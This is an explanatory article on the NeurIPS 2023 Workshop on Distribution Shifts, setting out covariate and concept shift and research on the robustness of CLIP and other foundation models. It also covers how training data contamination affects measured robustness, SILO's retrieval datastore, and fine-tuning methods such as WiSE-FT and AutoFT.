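# The NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Distribution Shifts: New Frontiers with Foundation Models

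## The workshop, its questions and the ideas behind them

The NeurIPS 2023 Workshop on Distribution Shifts: New Frontiers with Foundation Models was a one-day meeting held in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, as part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main annual conferences in machine learning. It covered distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data the model receives in use. Researchers had worked on the problem for years, mostly with models they built for a single task. By 2023 many were starting from large pretrained models instead, and the organisers wanted to know how much of the problem those models removed.

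The organizers' standard example, on the workshop page (NeurIPS, 2023), is a medical model that can fail systematically on patients from a hospital not represented in its training data. They named wildlife conservation, robotics, education and criminal justice among the other fields where such shifts had substantially degraded performance.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease (the label, Y) from the patient's age, symptoms and test results (the input, X). The joint distribution of inputs and labels has two factors:

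P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

Either factor can differ between hospitals. In covariate shift, only P(X) changes. For example, the second hospital may treat older patients, but patients of the same age with the same symptoms are equally likely to have the disease at both hospitals. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. Patients of the same age with the same symptoms then have a different chance of disease at the second hospital, perhaps because an unrecorded risk factor is more common in that town.

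The remedies differ too. Under covariate shift the correct rule stays the same, so training on more kinds of patients can help. Under concept shift the old rule is wrong at the new hospital, and more records from the first hospital will not show that. Somebody has to collect labels at the new hospital or measure the missing factor.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined how often each kind of shift occurs in tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. Two of its four authors took part in the workshop, Peng Cui as a speaker and Hongseok Namkoong as an organiser. The study's testbed, as revised in 2025, has 172 pairs of distributions from eight datasets. Concept shifts were the most common kind in it, although machine learning research had concentrated on covariate shift. The study also ran 45 methods in 90,000 configurations and found that algorithms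 designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The robust algorithms included distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model for the worst case within a chosen range around the training distribution. The type of model and the tuning of its settings mattered more than the size or shape of that range. Eight tabular datasets can't establish how common each kind of shift is in images or text, but the results are a reason not to assume that every shift is a gap in coverage.

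### Foundation models and CLIP

The term "foundation model" comes from a Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. It means a model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The Stanford group chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished on its own and serves as the base for others. The first stage of training is called pretraining. It usually needs no human labels, because the training task comes from the data themselves, such as predicting a missing word from the rest of a sentence. Fine-tuning is later training on a narrower dataset for a particular task.

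Training a model in two stages involves at least three distributions: the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data and the data the model is used on. In one of the report's examples, developers might pretrain a model that predicts poverty from satellite images on unlabelled images from the whole world, fine-tune it on labelled examples from Nigeria and use it in Malawi, where labels are scarce. Nigeria is in-distribution and Malawi is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data includes images from both countries. The two terms therefore have a definite meaning only when the training set is specified.

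Much of the research on foundation models under shift concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn images and texts into lists of numbers in a common space. The researchers trained CLIP in batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of N pairs has N² possible image-text matches, of which N are correct. Training raises the similarity of the N correct matches and lowers that of the other N² − N.

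This training makes it possible to classify images zero-shot, that is, without labelled examples of the task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, set out the procedure. For each class c the user writes a caption such as "a photo of a c". The text encoder h converts each caption s into numbers, the image encoder g does the same for the image x, and the prediction is the class whose caption is most similar:

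predicted class = argmax over j of ⟨g(x), h(sⱼ)⟩

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 object classes. CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on this dataset without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

ImageNet also supplied the tests of robustness. Researchers had built several test sets with the same object classes, or some of them, in other styles or conditions. Wortsman and colleagues relied chiefly on five:

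- ImageNetV2, a fresh collection of photographs that follows the procedure of the original test set
- ImageNet-R, renditions such as paintings and sculptures of 200 classes
- ImageNet-Sketch, sketches instead of photographs
- ObjectNet, objects in a variety of scenes, with 113 classes in common with ImageNet
- ImageNet-A, natural images of 200 classes that a ResNet-50 had misclassified

All five are natural shifts, meaning that nobody altered the images after collecting them. Synthetic shifts add noise, blur or artificial fog to existing images. The natural shifts resemble covariate shift more than concept shift, because a drawing of a lemon still has the label "lemon". People often label such images about as accurately as ordinary photographs. A model's success on these shifts is therefore weak evidence that it would work in a hospital where the same symptoms carry a different risk than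 in its training data.

### Effective robustness

Comparing models' accuracies on a shifted test set can be misleading. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy fell by 14 points and A's fell by 5. Part of B's score on the shifted data only reflects that B is a better classifier in general.

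To separate the two effects, the group plotted 78 standard ImageNet models, with accuracy on the ordinary test set on one axis and accuracy under shift on the other. After a logit transformation of both axes, which replaces an accuracy a by log(a / (1 − a)), the points lay close to a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and nearly as good for ObjectNet (0.95). The line yields a function β, the accuracy under shift that one expects from an ordinary model with a given standard accuracy. Effective robustness is whatever a model f achieves beyond that:

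ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. If the line predicted 65% for model A and 78% for model B, A's effective robustness would be +10 points and B's would be −2.

Taori and colleagues pointed out limits to their measure. The baseline may follow another trend on other shifts, or depend on more than standard accuracy. A model can also have a high ρ and still be less accurate under shift. Networks trained to withstand tiny deliberate changes to pixels had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate under shift than without that training. The researchers therefore also asked for improvement in plain accuracy under shift, which they called relative robustness.

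By this standard, the field had made little progress by 2020. In tests of 204 models under 213 conditions, the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more diverse datasets, and some models trained on 100 times the usual amount of data still gained nothing.

A year later, Radford and colleagues reported that CLIP, used zero-shot, shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shift by up to 75%. Bommasani and colleagues compared a CLIP model with a conventional network that also scored 76% on ImageNet. CLIP was 6 points better on ImageNetV2 and 35 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. Both have the same standard accuracy and therefore the same β, so the whole difference counts as effective robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced the advantage to the training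 data. Radford and colleagues had already found that most of the advantage disappeared when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet.

All such comparisons are complicated by CLIP's training data, which did not include ImageNet's training set. ImageNet is therefore not in-distribution for CLIP in the way it is for the models used to fit β. For this reason, Wortsman and colleagues wrote of a "reference distribution" and a shifted one instead of using the usual terms. Radford and colleagues also cautioned that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that the pretraining data and the test data share.

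### The 2023 event and its predecessors

Nine researchers organised the workshop: Rebecca Roelofs and Jacob Eisenstein of Google, Fanny Yang of ETH Zurich, Hongseok Namkoong of Columbia University, Masashi Sugiyama of RIKEN and the University of Tokyo, Pang Wei Koh of the University of Washington, and Shiori Sagawa, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Yoonho Lee of Stanford University. The call for papers that Sugiyama (2023) sent to a Japanese mailing list on 5 September set a deadline of 2 October. Authors who could not travel to New Orleans could present in a short recorded video.

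The submission rules of NeurIPS (2023) limited papers to four pages of content, plus references and supplementary material that reviewers could skip. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. The workshop published no proceedings, and authors could submit work still under review elsewhere or send the same paper to a conference afterwards. Many of the papers were therefore early reports, and where a longer version exists, it is the better evidence.

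NeurIPS's *Workshop on Distribution Shifts* lists 57 papers, six as spotlight talks and 51 as posters. The previous year's edition accepted 96, according to NeurIPS (2022).

The 2021 edition, held online on 13 December, and the 2022 edition shared the theme *Connecting Methods and Applications*. The organisers wanted to bring algorithm developers together with experts from fields where distribution shifts cause harm. They encouraged papers that only described a shift and its effects in an application, without proposing a new algorithm, and especially wanted applications that machine learning researchers seldom discuss. The 2022 speakers and panellists included an ecologist, a political scientist and a sociolinguist.

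In 2023 the organisers kept the hospital example and the list of affected fields, but moved the focus from the application to the model. All five final speakers were machine learning researchers, one of whom specialised in biomedicine. The call still welcomed papers on distribution shift that did not involve foundation models. NeurIPS also held a related workshop on the same day, on the robustness of few-shot and zero-shot learning in foundation models.

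### The four questions of the call

*Empirical trends.* Fine-tuned foundation models had the best results on several datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of shifts from real applications such as wildlife cameras and satellite imagery, but they still performed substantially worse out of distribution than in distribution. The organisers wanted to know which properties of the models produced the gains, such as pretraining data diversity or model size, and whether larger models did worse on any shifts.

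They had reason to expect exceptions, because Sagawa, Koh and Hashimoto had co-written the robustness chapter of the 2021 Stanford report. The chapter called foundation models a promising approach but "not a panacea". One exception it gave was the spurious correlation, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails elsewhere, as when a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them. Another was change over time, since the language models of 2021 needed retraining to reflect new facts. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was also much lower on satellite images.

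The general web data used for pretraining does not resemble the data of a particular task, most of all for specialised work such as processing medical text. This distribution shift exists before anyone adapts or deploys the model. In their call for papers, the organisers asked how it affects later performance and what developers can do about it during pretraining.

*Adaptation.* When a few examples are not enough for a foundation model to perform well on a specialised task, developers have to adapt it, often by fine-tuning. Earlier work had found that this can reduce the robustness that made the model attractive, and the organisers asked why this happens and how to avoid it.

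Most research on distribution shift had dealt with classifiers, which assign labels, whereas many foundation models generate text or images. It is less obvious what a shift is for these models, or how to measure its effects. For example, a user may enter a kind of prompt that was rare in the training data, or want output from a distribution unlike that of the web. The organisers also saw an opportunity to supplement the training data of ordinary classifiers with generated examples.

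They added that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a familiar method for making chatbots follow instructions and avoid harm, is itself an attempt to address the shift between pretraining and use. In its common form, people compare answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This stretches the concept of distribution shift somewhat. In the hospital case, one can check the model on a second set of patients, but no complete collection of preferred answers exists for a chatbot, so the reward model stands in for one. The reward model has its own training distribution, so its scores may be wrong for answers unlike those that people compared.

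### Speakers and panel

Five researchers gave invited talks.

| Speaker | Affiliation | Title in the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Peng Cui | Tsinghua University | Towards Out-of-Distribution Generalization: Causality, Heterogeneity and Evaluation |
| Kate Saenko | Boston University and Meta | Generalization in the Age of Foundation Models |
| Aditi Raghunathan | Carnegie Mellon University | Robust Machine Learning With Foundation Models |
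| Hoifung Poon | Microsoft Research | Advancing Health at the Speed of AI |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | none given |

The September call named a sixth speaker, Balaji Lakshminarayanan of Google DeepMind, who does not appear in the final programme. Saenko, Raghunathan, Poon and Schmidt formed the closing panel.

Several speakers had worked directly on the research under discussion. Schmidt co-wrote the 2020 study that introduced effective robustness, and his group had helped create OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and LAION-5B, one of the public LAION collections of images and captions from the web. Poon's team had built BiomedCLIP and other models for medicine.

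Raghunathan gave a seminar under the same title at the University of Pennsylvania nine days before the workshop. In the seminar abstract, Raghunathan (2023) argued that fine-tuning on limited data brings distribution shift back in a different form, because the model loses some of what it learned in pretraining. Conversely, Raghunathan argued, some pretrained knowledge is hard to remove, which makes it risky to rely too heavily on fine-tuning for safety.

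## What pretraining data contributes to robustness

Before the workshop, Ludwig Schmidt had already argued that researchers seeking robustness paid too little attention to training data. His lecture slides, *Empirical science of ML*, describe the usual practice as keeping the dataset fixed and improving the model. Thousands of papers propose new architectures, loss functions and optimisation procedures, while few experiment with the training data. In a February 2023 seminar at RIKEN-AIP, a Japanese research centre, Schmidt asked whether changing the model or the data was the more promising route to robustness. CLIP's robustness turned out to come from its pretraining dataset.

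The evidence came from *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, by Alex Fang, Schmidt and five colleagues. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, and the group tested five of them as possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the training captions, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective, which matches images with their captions within a batch.

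Earlier work had already ruled out dataset size alone as the explanation for effective robustness. Training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy on both the standard and the shifted test set, but the model stays on the same line relating the two accuracies, so its effective robustness does not change.

Captions were harder to test because no suitable dataset had both captions and class labels for the same images. Fang and colleagues built one by recovering the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs that came from Flickr. They trained some models on the captions, as in CLIP, and others on the class labels. Both kinds followed roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

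They also ran the reverse test on YFCC-15M, a dataset of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does produce robustness. They first pretrained a model on the images alone, teaching it to match two altered versions of the same picture. Then they labeled 1.7 million images by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the model on them as an ordinary classifier. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same dataset. The two models had similar effective robustness. Changing the prompts made no real difference. Contrastive training on ImageNet images alone gave little or no robustness.

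Captions therefore help indirectly, because web images that already have text need no human labellers and developers can collect a much wider range of them. The experiments don't show which property of this wider range matters. Schmidt's slides name "diversity" as well as scale. Diverse images might teach a model to recognise dogs even in styles missing from its training data, or the web data might already contain the styles used in the test.

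### Removing the closest matches to the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) presented one test of this in a workshop talk, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* ImageNet-Sketch is out-of-distribution relative to ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but it is much less clear that it is out-of-distribution relative to LAION. The group found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, against 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in the training data, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

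To find out how much of CLIP's accuracy depended on such images, the researchers removed them and trained CLIP again. The procedure had four steps.

1. They took the image encoder g of an existing CLIP model, whose output for each image is a point in an "embedding space". The similarity of images a and b is the cosine of the angle between their points:

   s(a, b) = ⟨g(a), g(b)⟩ / (‖g(a)‖ · ‖g(b)‖)

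2. For each test image t, they found its nearest neighbour in a training set D and recorded the similarity:

   S(t, D) = max over x in D of s(t, x)

   They called the collection of these values for a whole test set the "similarity gap" between D and the test set.

3. They deleted an image x from LAION whenever s(t, x) > S(t, ImageNet) for any test image t. What remained was no closer to any test image than ImageNet is.

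4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images and tested it zero-shot.

The group started with a version of LAION with about 200 million images, from which they had removed internal duplicates. They added ImageNet's training images, each with a simple caption, so that the similarity gap after pruning would exactly equal ImageNet's. For ImageNet-Sketch, the rule deleted 8.3 million images.

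The model trained on the pruned data scored 68.34% on ImageNet and 44.78% on ImageNet-Sketch. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score roughly 14% on the sketches. In the notation introduced earlier:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁) ≈ 44.78 − 14 ≈ 31 points

Without pruning, the model scored 50.21% on the sketches, an effective robustness of about 36 points. The 8.3 million closest images therefore accounted for only about 5 of those 36 points. Pruning against ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, lowered the score on that test by 3.4 points. For the other four test sets, pruning changed the model's accuracy by less than 1%.

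Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that similarity to the test images could not be the main explanation, and that CLIP learned more general features from the scale and diversity of its data. However, they did not "analyze or claim to analyze" CLIP's true out-of-distribution performance. That would have meant removing every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could say exactly what counts as a sketch, since a tattoo or a small drawing on an object in a photograph might qualify.

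### Removing a whole style

A year later, the same five researchers and two new colleagues attempted it anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) distinguishes two problems. Sample contamination is the presence in the training data of copies or near-copies of particular test images. Domain contamination is the presence of other images of the same kind, such as a sketch of a cat when the test image is a sketch of a dog. The 2023 pruning dealt only with sample contamination.

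The group hand-labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 images from the test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, because photographs keep fine surface detail that drawings and paintings usually simplify. Ambiguous cases included collages and images that were mostly text. The researchers then trained classifiers on the LAION labels and made them strict enough that about 98% of the images they accepted in a category belonged there. This left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

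The classifiers found that at least 6.4% of the 2023 images left after pruning against all six tests at once were renditions. That is more than 11 million images, compared with about 5,000 in ImageNet's training set by the same strict count. The pruned data were as far from each test image as ImageNet was, but still contained many drawings and paintings.

The decisive comparison was between CLIP models trained on equal numbers of images. The researchers also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since some sets meant to contain renditions included photographs.

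| Training data, 57 million images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| The same, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of LAION | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. Swapping in renditions alone closed the gap (middle row), so the many ambiguous images in the random sample are not needed to explain its advantage.

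Both sets of results can be correct, because the two experiments removed different amounts of sketch data. In 2023 the group deleted sketches that closely resembled a test sketch and left millions of others. A model could still learn from photographs what a dog looks like and from other sketches how people draw animals, and then combine the two. The 2023 paper raised this possibility. In 2024 the researchers removed the other sketches too, and most of the advantage disappeared. The 44.78% figure is still correct, but it comes from a model that had seen many sketches, so it is poor evidence that CLIP can cope with an unfamiliar style.

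On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, CLIP models trained only on natural images had about the same effective robustness as those trained on all of LAION. Photographs also helped a little with renditions, since models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

The largest training set in the 2024 comparison was about a seventh the size of OpenAI's. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger sets, because the relative loss was about the same at every size from 4 million to 57 million images. They also expect it to hold for other kinds of images, but they tested only renditions.

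Schmidt's main claim is compatible with all this. The notes for Stanford's *CS525*, which Schmidt taught in January 2026, still attribute CLIP's robustness to better training data. For sketches and paintings, though, "better" now fairly plainly means that the data included such images. A developer who expects a particular shift should check whether the pretraining data cover it before relying on the dataset's size.

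### Biases that pretraining leaves in place

Pretraining coverage is not enough if the model learns a bad rule from the fine-tuning data. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two ways a fine-tuned model can fail.

- *Poor extrapolation.* The model meets inputs that could not plausibly have come from the fine-tuning data, such as night photographs when all the training photographs were taken by day. They called this an out-of-support shift.
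- *Dataset bias.* Nothing in the new data is unfamiliar, but a spurious correlation from the training data no longer holds. For example, 90% of the cats in the training photographs may be indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, while the new photographs reverse the pattern. This is an in-support shift.

Both examples are covariate shifts, because a cat photographed outdoors or at night is still labeled a cat. The paper's rule of thumb is that pretraining helps with extrapolation but does not remove biases.

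A simple model shows why. In logistic regression, each input x is a list of numbers, the label y is +1 or −1, and the model learns weights w by minimising

L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−y · w·x))

Gradient descent starts from initial weights, either random or pretrained, and adjusts them in small steps. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs. Now suppose one of the numbers in x measures darkness, and it is zero in every daytime photograph. No step can then change the weight on darkness, which keeps its initial value. More generally, if all the training inputs lie in a subspace W, and the loss has a minimum, training ends at

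ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init perpendicular to W)

The first term, w*, depends only on the fine-tuning data. For any input inside W, the second term contributes nothing, so a pretrained model and a randomly initialised one make identical predictions. If indoor backgrounds predict cats in the training data, both models learn to use them. The starting weights matter only for inputs outside W, such as the night photographs.

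The theorem covers a linear model trained until it converges, and large networks can behave differently. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP only lightly, it kept substantial robustness even under an in-support shift, but its overall accuracy was lower.

With ordinary fine-tuning, their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. They compared 55 pretrained models, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 models trained on ImageNet from scratch. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the pretrained models had substantial effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, the best of the 55 gained only 1.80 points, although the largest had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs. ImageNetV2 closely resembles ImageNet, so it requires little extrapolation. The 6-point advantage on ImageNetV2 described earlier was for zero-shot CLIP, without this fine-tuning.

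ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch differ in many respects, so the group also created its own shifts by tinting ImageNet images. When half the training images had a colour specific to their class and the test images had random colours, pretraining gave almost no effective robustness. It helped considerably when only the test images were tinted. When 90% of the training images had their class colour, pretraining helped somewhat, perhaps because the model could extrapolate from the few counterexamples.

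If pretraining handles extrapolation, the fine-tuning data doesn't need to be large or varied, as long as it is unbiased. One test of this idea used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. A model trained on it to recognise blond hair can partly rely on gender and then fail on blond men.

The group took photographs of women and used an image-editing model to change the hair colour, keeping each original with its edited copy so that age, hairstyle and everything else appeared equally often with both hair colours. Fine-tuning a CLIP model on just 64 of these images made it more robust than fine-tuning it on all of CelebA, as measured by accuracy on the combination of gender and hair colour that the model classified least accurately. The model fine-tuned on the 64 images also extrapolated better to men, who were absent from those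 images, than models trained from scratch, which needed many more images to reach comparable accuracy.

The number 64 somewhat understates the data used, because the researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over repeated samples from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images. A team with only 64 could not do this. Still, it is far more realistic to correct a small dataset by hand than a web-scale one, which would be impractical.

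Pretraining can even introduce a bias. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a model that learned to recognise tennis balls while pretraining on ImageNet. The model was still highly sensitive to tennis balls after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class, unlike a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

### Supplying the missing data at inference

Sometimes developers know what their pretraining data lack but have a reason not to train on it. In *SILO Language Models*, also the subject of a workshop talk, the reason was copyright. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models only on text that is in the public domain or permissively licensed. In the mixture for their main experiments, 59% of the text was code, 27% was legal documents and 0.2% was news, and there were no general web pages. Most everyday writing was therefore out-of-distribution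 for the model.

The researchers measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that come next. They compared SILO with Pythia, a model of similar size trained with similar computing power on the Pile, a broad collection that includes much copyrighted text. The two models were nearly equal on court opinions, at 5.7 for SILO and 5.6 for Pythia. On news, SILO scored 23.3 and Pythia scored 12.0, which means Pythia was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words or word fragments. SILO tended to fall further behind on types of text that overlapped less with its training data (r = −0.72).

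SILO makes up for this with a datastore, a searchable collection of text that the model consults during use but never trains on. For every word in the collection, the datastore holds the word itself and a numerical representation of the text before it. When SILO has to predict the next word, it looks for stored passages that resemble the current one and favours the words that followed them. It then mixes this prediction with the network's own:

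P(next word) = λ · P_network + (1 − λ) · P_datastore

λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Copyright holders can have their text deleted from the datastore without any retraining.

| Type of text | SILO alone | SILO with datastore | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Company emails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
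| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of all eight types tested | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastore closed 91% of the gap (7.0 of 7.7 points). SILO outperformed Pythia on news, clinical notes and emails, but closed only 28% of the gap on books. A simpler method, which pastes a retrieved passage into the model's input, closed 27% of the average gap. With this method, the prediction still comes entirely from the network, which was never trained on that kind of text.

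The comparison favours SILO because Pythia had no datastore. When Min and colleagues gave Pythia one, it improved too and outperformed SILO. They traced most of the remaining difference to the predictions of SILO's network, and little to how the network represents text for searching the datastore.

They also built a separate datastore for each test from the same source as the test text, so the news test had a datastore of similar news. SILO therefore had in-distribution text available for every prediction, but a developer using this setup would need to know in advance what users will ask about. Shao (2023), in *Retrieval-Based Language Models Using a Multi-Domain Datastore*, relaxed this condition by combining many types of text in one datastore. The combined datastore worked about as well as a matched one, or better, on the types of text it included.

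## Adapting a pretrained model without losing robustness

SILO's datastore does not change the model's weights. Most developers adapt a model by changing them, which can undo some of the gains from pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues measured this effect by fine-tuning all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. The last column gives the result of a remedy described below.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Weights averaged |
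|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet and by 6 on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles it. Accuracy fell on the other four sets, by as much as 12 points on ImageNet-A.

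### Why fine-tuning can hurt

An image classifier has a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final layer, the head, which turns those numbers into a class. Linear probing trains only the head, while full fine-tuning trains both parts. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on ten distribution shifts. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution, against 83% for linear probing, but 59% out-of-distribution, against 66%.

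They explained the difference with a linear network, f(x) = v · Bx, where B is the feature extractor and v the head. Suppose, for example, that the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The head only has to learn to multiply by 2. But x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

- Linear probing learns v = 2. The model is then correct for every input, including those where x₂ is not zero.
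- Full fine-tuning, starting from v = 1, adjusts the head and the feature's weight on x₁ together. Both rise to √2, and since √2 · √2 = 2, the training error is zero. The weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is zero in every training example. The model therefore computes √2 · (√2x₁ + x₂), or about 2x₁ + 1.41x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features only along directions present in the training data. The new head fits only these changed features. Stopping early does not help; in the example, v moves from 1 to 1.41 and never reaches 2.

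To remedy this, they trained the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head would already be 2, so the second stage would have nothing to correct. On the ten shifts, this two-step method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

The theory assumes good pretrained features and a large shift. With weaker pretraining, or a test set very close to the training data, full fine-tuning could do better than linear probing out-of-distribution too. A poor starting head also can't be the only cause of lost robustness. Wortsman and colleagues started from CLIP's zero-shot head, which already worked well, and their fine-tuned model still lost almost 5 points on the shifted sets.

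### Averaging the weights

The remedy in the table's last column is WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues proposed it in 2021, and their co-authors included two of the workshop's organisers, Roelofs and Namkoong, and one of its speakers, Schmidt. The developer fine-tunes the model as usual, then averages each weight with its value before fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

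θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one. With α = 0.5, the averaged model was more accurate than either of them on all six test sets. It is also no larger or slower than the original.

Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a useless model. Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works, apparently because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one and stayed close enough that accuracy remains high all along the line between their weights.

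The benefit is easiest to understand when only the head has been fine-tuned, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' outputs. When the models disagree about an image, the averaged prediction tends to match that of the more confident one. Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under shift, so the averaged prediction tended to match that of the model that was more accurate on that kind of data.

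Their experiments also showed that developers can't reliably identify the more robust training settings by checking only in-distribution accuracy. Two learning rates, which control the size of each training step, gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points.

### Choosing the settings on shifted data

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead used a small set of shifted examples to choose the settings. Choi and colleagues presented the method at the workshop as a poster, *AutoFT: Robust Fine-Tuning by Optimizing Hyperparameters on OOD Data*, and subtitled the longer 2024 version *Learning an Objective for Robust Fine-Tuning*. Of the six authors, Yoonho Lee was a workshop organiser and Raghunathan was a speaker.

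AutoFT has an outer loop that searches for settings and an inner loop that tries them out.

1. The outer loop proposes a learning rate, a weight decay, a random seed and nine weights, w₁ to w₉, which determine what the model will minimise.
2. The inner loop briefly fine-tunes CLIP on the ordinary training data, minimising L = Σ wᵢLᵢ. Three of the nine terms measure classification error in different ways, two concern the model's confidence, two penalise large weights, and two penalise distance from the pretrained weights.
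3. The outer loop scores the resulting model on up to 1,000 labelled examples from a different distribution, the OOD validation set. It uses the scores so far to propose better settings.
4. After 500 trials, in the case of the WILDS datasets, the developer fine-tunes the model properly with the best settings and tests it on further distributions that neither loop has used.

The inner loop never trains on the validation examples. Its runs are short (ten steps each for WILDS), so on most benchmarks the whole search adds at most 5% to the compute used for ordinary fine-tuning.

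The two WILDS datasets were iWildCam (wildlife camera photographs) and FMoW (satellite images). With a large CLIP model and WiSE-FT averaging, AutoFT raised the best published OOD macro F1 score on iWildCam from 46.0 to 52.0. Macro F1 gives rare species as much weight as common ones. On FMoW, accuracy in the worst region rose from 50.3% to 51.8%.

A comparison on a smaller CLIP model, without averaging, better isolates the effect of the search. FLYP, the strongest earlier method here, fine-tunes CLIP with the image-caption objective used in pretraining.

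| Method | iWildCam, ID | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, ID | FMoW, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.7 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 44.5 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| FLYP | 52.2 | 35.6 | 68.6 | 41.3 |
| AutoFT | 51.0 | 38.3 | 67.1 | 42.3 |

On the two datasets in the table, AutoFT scored 2.7 and 1.0 points higher than FLYP out-of-distribution (OOD) and slightly lower in-distribution. The earlier warning about fine-tuning applies less to these datasets, because the risk of losing robustness is greatest on tasks that the pretrained model already does well. CLIP barely works on them without fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning at least doubled its OOD scores and beat linear probing on both.

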